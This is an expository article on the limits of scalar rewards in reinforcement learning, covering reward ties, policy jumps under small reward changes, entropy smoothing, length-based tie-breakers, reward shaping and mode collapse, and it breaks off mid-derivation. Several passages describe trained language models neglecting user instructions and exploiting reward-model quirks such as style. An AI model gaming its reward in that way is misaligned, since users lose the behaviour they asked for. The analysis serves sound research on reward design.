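# Reinforcement learning when a single numeric reward cannot express the goal

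## Rewards, policies and optimal behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, robots that walk and, in recent years, large language models.

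In all of these uses, somebody has to write the goal as a reward. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward is a scalar, meaning one number per step. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but that number has to combine speed, safety, cost and taste, which fails for some goals. Understanding how it fails requires the model of decision-making that underlies most reinforcement learning.

### The Markov decision process

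A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of:

- a set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself, with a rule for where it starts;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R(s, a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

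"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Earlier events matter only as far as the current state records them.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. It is deterministic if it gives one action probability 1 in each state, and stationary if it does not change over time. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and the agent's task is to find a policy that maximises the expected return $J(\pi)$.

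In a simple example, a cutting machine is either fresh or worn, and each day its operator either runs it or services it. Running a fresh machine earns 3 and leaves it worn. Running a worn machine earns 1, and it stays worn. Servicing earns 0 and gives a fresh machine the next day. The machine starts fresh, and $\gamma = 0.5$. Practitioners usually choose 0.9 or more, but 0.5 keeps the sums short.

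Two states and two actions give four deterministic policies. An operator who always runs the machine collects 3, 1, 1, 1 and so on, for a return of $3 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 4$. An operator who runs it when fresh and services it when worn collects 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, also for a return of 4. The remaining two policies service the machine when it is already fresh, so the machine never leaves that state and never earns anything.

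The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ once and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

A star marks the best achievable versions. For the machine, $V^*(\text{fresh}) = 4$ and $V^*(\text{worn}) = 2$, which gives:

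- fresh, run: $3 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$
- fresh, service: $0 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2$
- worn, run: $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$
- worn, service: $0 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2$

A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state it reaches, it takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$. So a finite MDP always has at least one optimal policy that is both deterministic and stationary, which we can construct by choosing an action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state and breaking ties in any fixed way. In the machine example, running the machine is strictly better when it is fresh, and the two actions tie when it is worn.

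### Return as a count of visits

There is another way to compute the return, and most of the results about what rewards can and cannot do follow from it. Rather than adding up rewards day by day, count how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits counting for less:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots,$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The literature calls $d_\pi$ the occupancy measure, or the discounted visitation. The expected return is then the reward for each pair times its visits:

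$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a).$$

The proof, which Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, write out in an appendix, takes a few lines. The expected return is a sum over time of each pair's probability times its reward. Since $R(s,a)$ is the same at every time step, one can swap the order of the sums and pull it out. For the machine the counts are:

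| Policy | Fresh, run | Fresh, service | Worn, run | Worn, service | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 |
| Run when fresh, service when worn | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 3 × 4/3 = 4 |
| Service when fresh (any choice when worn) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The return is linear in these visits but not in the action probabilities, so *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) first changes variables from policies to visits. Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin on the first day to choose between "always run" and "run when fresh, service when worn", then keeps to that choice for good. His expected visits are the averages of the first two rows, which are 7/6, 0, 1/2 and 1/3. A stationary policy with the same visits can be found by dividing the visits to each action by the total visits to its state. For running a worn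 machine this gives $\tfrac{1}{2} / (\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}) = 0.6$. The single coin toss therefore gives the same expected visits as a policy that runs a worn machine with probability 0.6 every day, whereas a daily probability of 0.5 would give different visits. This method does not determine the policy in states that the agent never visits, which is why the last row of the table covers two policies.

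Not every set of counts is possible. The visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from elsewhere:

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, d(s',a'),$$

where $\mu$ is the starting distribution. These equations are linear, so together with the requirement that no count is negative they describe a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. For the machine it is a triangle whose corners are the three rows of the table. Maximising reward is therefore a linear programme: among the points of the polytope, find those that lie furthest in the direction the reward sets.

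The corners of the polytope are the deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for problems that use the long-run average per step, provided that every policy settles into a single recurring group of states. A policy that randomises in some state is a blend of two policies that differ only in that state. Its visit frequencies lie strictly between theirs, so they cannot be a corner. The same reasoning works with discounting, for any state that the policy visits.

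A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some corner, which gives a second proof that some deterministic policy is optimal. If two corners tie for the maximum, every point on the line between them ties too, so any mixture of optimal policies is optimal. Conversely, if a mixture is optimal, every policy in it is optimal, because an average can equal the maximum only if everything being averaged does. So no Markov reward can make a non-deterministic policy the *only* optimal one.

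Some goals, such as visiting all states as evenly as possible or imitating an expert's pattern of visits, are not linear in the visit frequencies. Milosevic and Scherf handle these by computing a new reward from the current policy at each update, so one fixed reward no longer defines the task.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which states that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) trace it to 2004 in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) compare the hypothesis to the Church–Turing thesis in the theory of computation, in that researchers mostly take the hypothesis for granted and build on it.

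The hypothesis is only that for every goal there is a reward that captures it, not that a designer could find that reward or that an agent could learn from it. Bowling and colleagues make the loose phrase "well thought of" precise by treating a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The hypothesis then becomes that for every such preference there is a reward and a discount that rank policies exactly as the preference does. Bowling and colleagues allow the discount to vary from one transition to the next, so one formula covers endless tasks, tasks that end, and long-run averages.

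On this reading, the hypothesis holds for a goal exactly when the preferences behind it obey the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about delay. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, reject the hypothesis because of goals that involve several objectives, caution about risk, or what the agent could have done. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, because both allow that the hypothesis fails for some goals, which is enough to make it false as a universal claim.

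### Non-uniqueness and inexpressibility

Suppose the owner of the cutting machine wants it serviced whenever it is worn. Under the rewards above, her preferred policy is optimal, but so is never servicing the machine, so the reward fails to single out the policy she wants. This non-uniqueness is a fault of one particular reward. If running a worn machine earned 0.9 rather than 1, constant running would return 3.9 and servicing would still return 4.

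The repair is not always that easy. Wu and colleagues study a designer who can only add rewards, and only in certain states and within a budget, such as a network defender who plants decoys to mislead an attacker. They give examples in which the defender's payoff depends on which of several equally good plans the attacker chooses. They also show that in some ordinary cases no permitted set of added rewards leaves the attacker with a single best plan. The usual formulation assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, which seems optimistic.

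Inexpressibility is a different failure, in which no reward would work. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an example with two states and two actions, A and B. The designer wants the agent to use a different action in each state, but does not mind which action goes with which state. If AB is the policy that takes A in the first state and B in the second, only AB and BA are acceptable. But any reward that makes both of them optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so AA and BB are optimal too.

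Linearity gives the same answer in numbers. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an environment with a random starting state in which the agent expects to spend half its time in each state, whatever it does. There

$$J(AB) + J(BA) = J(AA) + J(BB),$$

because the same four rewards, with the same weights, appear on both sides. If AB and BA each return 10, then AA and BB add up to 20, and they cannot both be below 10. A tie-breaking bonus does not help as long as it too depends only on the current state and action, because the bonus then becomes part of the reward and the equation still holds.

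### What it means for a reward to express a task

Whether a task counts as inexpressible depends on how much one asks of the reward.

The weakest requirement for a reward function is that it makes the desired policy optimal. This is too easy to satisfy to be much use, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

A stricter requirement is that the wanted policy be the only optimal one. For any deterministic policy, a designer can nearly achieve this by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the wanted policy would do and 0 otherwise. The wanted policy then earns 1 at every step, and any departure from it in a state the agent reaches lowers the return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, conclude that if a task is just a single stationary, deterministic policy, every task is expressible and the question is "rather trivial". There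 is an exception, however, because two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches have the same return under any reward, as Abel and colleagues point out. A larger problem is that the designer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves the agent little to work out. Bowling and colleagues have a similar complaint about defining goals as behaviour.

The most demanding option is to require that the reward rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate prefer this because training in a complicated environment rarely finds an optimal policy, so the reward needs to correctly order the imperfect policies that training does find. Abel and colleagues use a small grid with a goal and a fire to show how ranking all policies differs from specifying only the best behaviour. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but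 leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. A full ranking settles that, but there are many rankings that no Markov reward can express. For example, an owner might prefer that the operator toss a coin to choose between two plans rather than simply follow either one. No Markov reward can express this preference, because the return of a mixture always lies between the returns of the plans being mixed.

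Abel and colleagues also consider tasks that fall between a single policy and a full ranking, such as a set of acceptable policies that should all be optimal, with every other policy worse. The AB and BA task is of this kind. Abel and colleagues consider rankings of trajectories too, which are sequences of states and actions. They prove that some tasks have no Markov reward, whether the task is a set of policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. So non-uniqueness can arise even when the designer has one definite policy in mind, but leaving aside unreachable states and randomising policies, inexpressibility can arise only when she wants several policies treated alike or ranked.

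### Language models as policies

Developers train large language models with a very simple form of the same scheme. The prompt is the state, the model's whole response is the action, and a score for the response is the reward. The score may come from a program that checks the final answer against a known solution, or from a second model trained on human comparisons of responses. The policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response. The episode ends after one action, so there is nothing to discount, and the expected return on a prompt is each response's probability times its score, summed over all responses. (One can also treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate action and the text so far as the state. The score then arrives with the last token, and the total reward is the same.) In a typical training step, the algorithm samples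 several responses to a prompt, scores them, and subtracts the average score from each score to get that response's advantage. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

When several responses tie for the highest reward, all policies that choose only among them tie as well. Suppose a bare correct answer and a correct answer after a page of working both score 1, and every other response scores 0. A model has an expected score of 1 whether it always gives the bare answer, always includes the working, or gives the bare answer 30% of the time and includes the working the other 70%.

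## A reward for correct answers only: several optimal policies and abrupt changes between them

Suppose a user asks a language model how many prime numbers there are below 30, and wants the working on a single line. The answer is ten. In training, the final number earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Three quite different responses earn the full score:

- one lists the ten primes on a single line and counts them;
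- one counts 1 as a prime and forgets 2, and still reaches ten because the mistakes cancel out;
- one lists the right primes but spreads the working over a page.

The user would be happy only with the single line of correct working, but under this reward all three responses tie.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses such ties by writing the user's full goal as the training reward plus a missing part, which here would cover sound working and the right format. Suppose the trained policy sometimes reaches a state where one of the best actions under the training reward does better on the missing part than the policy does on average. The policy then falls short of the full goal, because switching to that action would improve the missing part without lowering the training reward.

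The paper's main results are about small changes to the reward. Developers revise their grading programs, and reward models learned from human judgements contain errors, so it matters whether a slightly different reward leads to only slightly different behaviour.

### Smooth values, abrupt choices

A change in the reward first changes the optimal Q-values, then the set of best actions in each state, and finally the policy that picks from that set. The Q-values are well behaved. If $R$ and $R'$ are two rewards for the same problem, then

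$$\max_{s,a} |Q^*_{R'}(s,a) - Q^*_R(s,a)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \max_{s,a} |R'(s,a) - R(s,a)|.$$

A map with a bound of this kind is Lipschitz continuous, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is its Lipschitz constant. The bound follows because a Q-value is an immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the best Q-value available in the next state. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, and $D$ is the largest change in any Q-value, then $D \le \varepsilon + \gamma D$, which rearranges to $D \le \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

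The cutting machine from the previous section had $\gamma = 0.5$, so its constant is 2. Raising the reward for running a worn machine from 1 to 1.01 increases the value of running it from 2 to 2.02, the most that the bound allows.

The set of best actions is less stable. Before the change, running and servicing a worn machine were both worth 2. Afterwards, running is worth 2.02 and servicing 2.005, so servicing is no longer optimal. If the reward had gone down to 0.99 instead, running would be worth 1.99 and servicing 2, so only servicing would be optimal.

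A small change in the reward can remove actions from the optimal set, but it cannot add an action that was clearly worse. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, each Q-value moves by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so an action that trails the best one by a gap $\delta$ stays worse as long as $\varepsilon < \delta(1-\gamma)/2$. For a fresh machine the gap is 2, so running it remains the best choice under any change smaller than 0.5. Xu proves the general version, called upper hemi-continuity, and also that the policy varies continuously around a reward if every state has a single best action under that reward and all rewards near it. When the number of actions is finite, the policy then stays exactly the same until the reward has changed by some minimum amount.

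At a tie there is no such margin. Proving this takes some care, because raising the reward for one tied action can raise the value of the others too, if they lead back to the same state later. (This happened above, where servicing went from 2 to 2.005.) The proof in *The Policy Cliff* gets around the difficulty by working backwards. Start with the Q-values one would like to have, $Q_\varepsilon$, which equal the old ones except that one tied action gets an extra $\varepsilon$ and no other tied action in that state gets anything. Then solve for the reward that produces them:

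$$R_\varepsilon(s,a) = Q_\varepsilon(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q_\varepsilon(s',a').$$

The first term differs from its old value by at most $\varepsilon$ and the second by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, so no reward changes by more than $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. This can be as small as one likes, and yet the favoured action is now the only best one. Any policy that used to pick a different tied action has to switch. Here is the construction for the cutting machine, with an extra 0.01 for servicing it when worn:

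| State and action | Old Q-value | New Q-value | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, run | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.995 |
| Fresh, service | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Worn, run | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Worn, service | 2 | 2.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

No reward has moved by more than 0.01, but an operator who never serviced the machine must now service it every other day.

One might hope that a policy which spreads its probability evenly over the tied actions would be more stable. It also jumps. With $m$ tied actions, each starts with probability $1/m$. After the change, one of them has probability 1 and the rest have 0. The usual measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

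$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) + (m-1)\frac{1}{m}\right] = \frac{m-1}{m}.$$

That is 0.5 for two tied actions, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred, however small the change in the reward. A reward for correct answers creates many ties because a correct solution can be worded in many ways.

These jumps barely affect the return. By the Lipschitz bound, the best achievable value moves by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so a developer who watches only the average reward during training could miss a complete change in behaviour.

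The theorems describe exact optimal policies, which training only approximates. Which of the tied responses training leads to depends on the algorithm and the starting model, as the next section discusses.

### Smoothing the policy with entropy

One remedy is to keep the policy from committing fully to a single action. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus $\alpha H$ to the reward at each step, where the entropy $H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its probability. The optimal policy then has the softmax form

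$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/\alpha)},$$

where $Q$ now includes future entropy bonuses. The number $\alpha$ is the temperature.

If two actions are tied and the reward for one increases by 0.001, a policy that always takes the best action moves all of its probability to that action. A softmax policy at temperature 0.1 increases that action's probability from 0.5 to $1/(1 + e^{-0.01})$, or about 0.5025.

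Xu proves that this holds generally. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, then in every state the total variation distance between the old and new softmax policies is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

The proof combines two facts: the Lipschitz bound on Q-values still holds with the entropy bonus, and softmax probabilities vary smoothly with their inputs. In the example, nothing happens after the first action, so $\gamma$ can be 0 and the bound is 0.005, twice the actual change of 0.0025.

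The bound gets looser as $\gamma$ grows. For the same change and temperature, it is 0.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and reaches 1 at $\gamma = 0.995$. Two policies can never be more than 1 apart, so the bound tells us nothing when $\gamma$ is 0.995 or higher. This is a problem for language models, which developers commonly train with no discount ($\gamma = 1$).

One also cannot simply assume a discount, because discounting removes many of the ties. If each token is an action and $\gamma = 0.999$, a final reward of 1 has a discounted value of about 0.91 at the start of a 100-token response and about 0.37 at the start of a 1,000-token response. The discount therefore penalizes longer responses, and the three answers about primes would tie only if they had the same length. So the ties between short and long answers that *The Policy Cliff* discusses require $\gamma = 1$, but its theorems assume $\gamma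 < 1$.

For a single response, we can avoid this problem by treating the whole response as one action, as in the previous section. There are no later steps, so the Q-value is the score and the bound becomes $\varepsilon/(2\alpha)$. This does not help with tasks that run for many steps and have no fixed end. Without a discount, even the expected return can jump as the policy changes, although *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that such jumps occur only at the boundary of the set of policies, where some action has probability zero. A softmax policy is never on that boundary because it gives every action a positive probability.

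A softmax policy is stable, but it also leaves some probability on bad actions. The table shows both effects for whole responses, where a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The middle column shows the effect of again adding 0.001 to one of two tied actions.

| Temperature | Probability of the favoured action | How many times likelier a given correct response is than a given wrong one |
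|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50025 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.5025 | about 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.525 | about $10^{43}$ |
| 0.001 | 0.731 | about $10^{434}$ |

A factor of 22,000 sounds safe, but there are far more ways to be wrong than right. With 22,000 possible wrong responses for every correct one, a model at temperature 0.1 would be right only about half the time. Lowering the temperature fixes this and brings the abrupt switch back. (A KL penalty, which developers often use instead, weights each response by its probability under the reference policy, so it mostly avoids this flood of nonsense.)

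Entropy also does not make the response the user wanted more likely than the others. The correct list of primes, the miscount that happens to give the right answer, and the page of working remain equally likely.

### Breaking a tie on purpose

The sensitivity that makes policies fragile can also be useful. Xu proves that for any two tied actions, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one strictly better. In the primes example, a small bonus for putting the working on one line would rule out the page-long answer, but not the lucky miscount, which may also fit on one line. To rule out the miscount, the developer needs a reward that depends on whether the steps are right, which is much harder to compute.

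Length is easier to measure. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for a requested number of tokens. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each mathematics problem, with targets drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] - 0.0003 \times |n_{\text{target}} - n|,$$

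where $n$ is the length of the response and the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Two correct answers no longer tie unless they miss the target by the same amount.

The method worked well on mathematics. Average length came within about 3% of the target, and accuracy was about 1% below that of the same model trained without length targets. The 3% figure understates the typical error, because responses that are too long cancel out those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, in which such errors do not cancel, was about 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%. On general-knowledge questions, which the training did not cover, even the average length was off by about 40%.

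L1's reward has the form of a tie-breaker, as *The Policy Cliff* presents it, but the penalty for missing the target length can outweigh the reward for a correct answer. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, and missing it by more than 3,333 lowers it by more than a correct answer adds. With a target of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 500 tokens scores −0.05, while a wrong answer of exactly 4,000 tokens scores 0.

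Even a much smaller penalty would do more than break ties, because a model is rarely certain to be right. Suppose that going 500 tokens over the target raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.7. This adds 0.10 to the expected reward, but the penalty subtracts 0.15, so the better policy is to stop early and be wrong more often. To only break ties, an added reward has to be smaller than every difference in expected correctness that the developer cares about. But if it is very small, noise in training may outweigh its effect.

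Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a second version, L1-Max, for cases where the requested length is only an upper limit. Its reward multiplies the two parts instead of adding them:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] \times \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big),$$

where "clip" cuts the value off at 0 and 1. A wrong answer now always scores 0, so no correct answer can score below a wrong one. A correct answer exactly at the limit scores 0.5 and shorter ones score more. This version matched the accuracy of the model trained without length targets. Clipping does create new ties, though. With $\alpha = 0.0003$, a correct answer that overshoots by 1,667 tokens or more scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both rewards on another reasoning model, with about 300 steps of the exact version followed by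 about 100 of the maximum version.

### Why potential-based shaping leaves ties alone

Developers often add rewards to make learning faster, for example by paying a robot for each step towards its goal. A careless bonus can change what is optimal: a robot that earns a reward for approaching the goal, and loses nothing for moving away, can go back and forth forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state, and adds

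$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole trajectory these additions cancel in pairs. The $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step meets $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the discounted second step, and so on. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, together with a final term that shrinks to nothing over a long discounted run. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out, the starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's return shifts by the same constant and the optimal policies are the same as before.

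This guarantee also covers ties. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shaping changes the optimal Q-values from $Q^*(s,a)$ to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, two actions that tied before still tie.

Suppose the owner of the cutting machine tries to encourage servicing by giving the fresh state a potential of 1 and the worn state a potential of 0. The reward for servicing a worn machine rises from 0 to 0.5, but the reward for running a fresh one falls from 3 to 2. A fresh machine is now worth 3, so servicing a worn one is worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$, and running the worn one is still worth 2. The lower reward for running the fresh machine the next day cancels the bonus for servicing.

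Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the transitions or the original reward, potential-based bonuses are the only ones sure to preserve optimal policies (apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant). A tie-breaking reward is meant to remove some policies from the optimal set, so it cannot have this guarantee, and the designer has to check for side effects in the particular problem.

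A language model's response ends after a finite number of tokens, usually with no discount, so the potential of the finished text does not shrink towards zero. Shaping therefore preserves the optimal policies only if all finished texts have the same potential. If well-formatted texts had a higher final potential, the tie would break, but only because shaping would then add a format bonus, spread over the response. Even when shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, it can affect how an agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one that starts from different Q-values. Shaping may therefore influence which tied action a learner ends up with, but only in the way that different starting Q-values would. The result applies to learners that store Q-values, and *A Unified Framework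 for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against assuming that it carries over to neural networks.

### Ties that a learned reward breaks by accident

When no program can check an answer, a reward model scores it. It almost never gives two answers exactly the same score. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that this is worse than having ties, because the model ranks equally good answers for reasons unrelated to quality.

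One of their examples is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah won the men's doubles, so both names are correct. A popular reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. Jack Sock, who did not win a title there that year, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. Training on these scores would strongly favour Djokovic, though the user has no reason to prefer him.

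Standard tests of reward models mostly miss this because they check whether a better response outscores a worse one. Viswanathan and colleagues consider a model that scores responses whose true quality is a whole number, with an error of less than half a point in either direction. The model always ranks a better response above a worse one, so it passes such tests perfectly. But it almost always gives equally good responses different scores, and if the error depends on an easily learned feature, such as style, the policy will learn to exploit it.

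They restore the ties by grouping responses whose scores are too close to separate and giving every response in a group the same reward. To decide which scores are too close, they run the reward model several times with random parts of its neural network switched off and use the spread of the results to estimate how uncertain each score is. In training runs tested on instruction following and mathematics, the grouped rewards were never significantly worse than the raw scores and often much better. However, grouping sometimes merges responses that differ in quality. With the ties restored, the reward also once again doesn't determine which of several equally good answers the model learns to give, so a developer who cares about that choice still needs to add a tie-breaker.

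### What happens in trained models

The best numbers on neglected instructions come from Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. They built a test of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. The strict score is the percentage of prompts on which the model follows every instruction. They then trained several models on about 40,000 mathematics problems in different ways. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, with correctness averaged over five separate mathematics benchmarks:

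| Training | Strict instruction following (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for correct answers | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| The same, plus 0.1 for marking off the reasoning | 14.52 | 24.80 |
| Imitation of worked solutions, no reward | 7.86 | 23.10 |

Correctness more than doubled under the reward for correct answers, and strict instruction following fell by about a third. Xu cites this as support for the theory because the reward was incomplete and the part it left out got worse. The other three models moved in the same direction, but only slightly. Their scores work out to losses of two, four and eight prompts out of 420, which could easily be chance, compared with 23 for Qwen2.5-7B.

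The results are consistent with an incomplete reward, but they do not establish that following and ignoring the instructions earned equal reward. Imitation, shown in the last row of the table, involves no reward, yet it damaged instruction following more than reinforcement learning did. Another possible cause, suggested by Fu and colleagues, is that long reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the final answer. When they repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, the strict score of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 43.81 to 59.29 with no further training, while its correctness fell from 70.00 to 63.81.

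They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward for correct answers only, using different limits on response length. The strict score rose from 17.14 to 19.05 with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, but fell to 14.29 with a limit of about 8,000. Neither run rewarded following instructions, so an incomplete reward does not by itself determine whether the behaviour it omits improves or worsens.

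Following the instructions and ignoring them may never have been tied. Most models in the study solved fewer problems when the prompt contained instructions. For Qwen3-14B, correctness fell from 71.43% to 64.29%. If following an instruction lowers the chance of a correct answer by 7 percentage points, then ignoring it is strictly better under a reward for correctness, and a bonus of 0.001 is too small to change that. The bonus would have to exceed 0.07, and the developer would then be accepting fewer correct answers in exchange for obedience. The third row of the table is consistent with such a trade, since the extra 0.1 came with lower correctness, but it is hard to interpret because that bonus was for marking off the reasoning with special tokens, not for following the user's instructions.

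The test also included the L1 models. The exact version scored 19.76 on strict instruction following, against 14.52 for the model it started from. Training on length may have helped the model follow instructions more generally, or it may only have made the responses shorter, which Fu and colleagues found to help.

Models also often ignore instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, on instructions about the language, format and length of their reasoning, and found that each model complied in fewer than 25% of cases. The study tested finished models, so it does not show whether the reward caused this.

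A direct test of the theory would change the reward slightly and see whether behaviour changes abruptly. Xu reports an experiment along these lines with a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, trained on prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each category. Two runs used the same data in the same proportions and differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model, but the resulting models performed quite differently on a range of safety and values benchmarks. A third run used the same reward models as the first but omitted about 200 ambiguous prompts from the data, which also made a large difference.

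One would expect these results if many policies were nearly tied. But the paper does not report how much the safety reward model changed, so it is unclear whether a small change had a large effect. It also reports no repeated runs with the same reward. Reinforcement learning results often vary between runs, as Xu acknowledges, so without repeats we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the reward. The paper lists the lack of systematic empirical tests among its limitations. A convincing test would train several models on each of a series of rewards that differ by known amounts, and check whether behaviour changes more between rewards than between repeats.

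## Which of several equally rewarded outcomes training settles on

In a graph-colouring puzzle, the solver gives each point of a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points match. Even a small puzzle can have half a dozen valid solutions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on such puzzles using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer. Any valid colouring received a reward of 1. The model solved more puzzles as training went on, but one solution came to dominate its correct answers, a narrowing that researchers call mode collapse.

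The colourings all earn a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't determine which one training settles on. That must depend on the training algorithm, the starting model or luck.

### Why the likelier of two equal outcomes gains

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) studies the simplest case, a single choice among a few outcomes. The policy stores a number $z_i$, called a logit, for each outcome and picks outcome $i$ with the softmax probability $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Plain policy gradient moves the logits in the direction that increases expected reward fastest.

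Raising $z_i$ slightly increases $p_i$ at rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_k$ at rate $p_i p_k$. The expected reward therefore changes at rate

$$p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i - \sum_{k \ne i} p_i p_k r_k = p_i (r_i - \bar r) = p_i a_i,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $a_i$ is the advantage. In very small steps, training moves each logit at this rate. Since $\log(p_i/p_j) = z_i - z_j$, we get

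$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

The factor $p_i$ appears because the algorithm learns from its own samples, so it reinforces a common outcome more often than a rare one. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more likely one becomes even more likely relative to the other.

Suppose three outcomes have rewards 1, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so the first two outcomes each have an advantage of 0.4. The log of the ratio of the first outcome's probability to the second's initially grows at rate $0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$.

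Sinha and colleagues describe what follows as a feedback loop in which the ratio grows exponentially. For tied outcomes we can check this exactly. The two correct outcomes always share the same advantage $a$, so $\dot z_1 / p_1 = \dot z_2 / p_2 = a$, where the dot means rate of change. Each $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$, which gives

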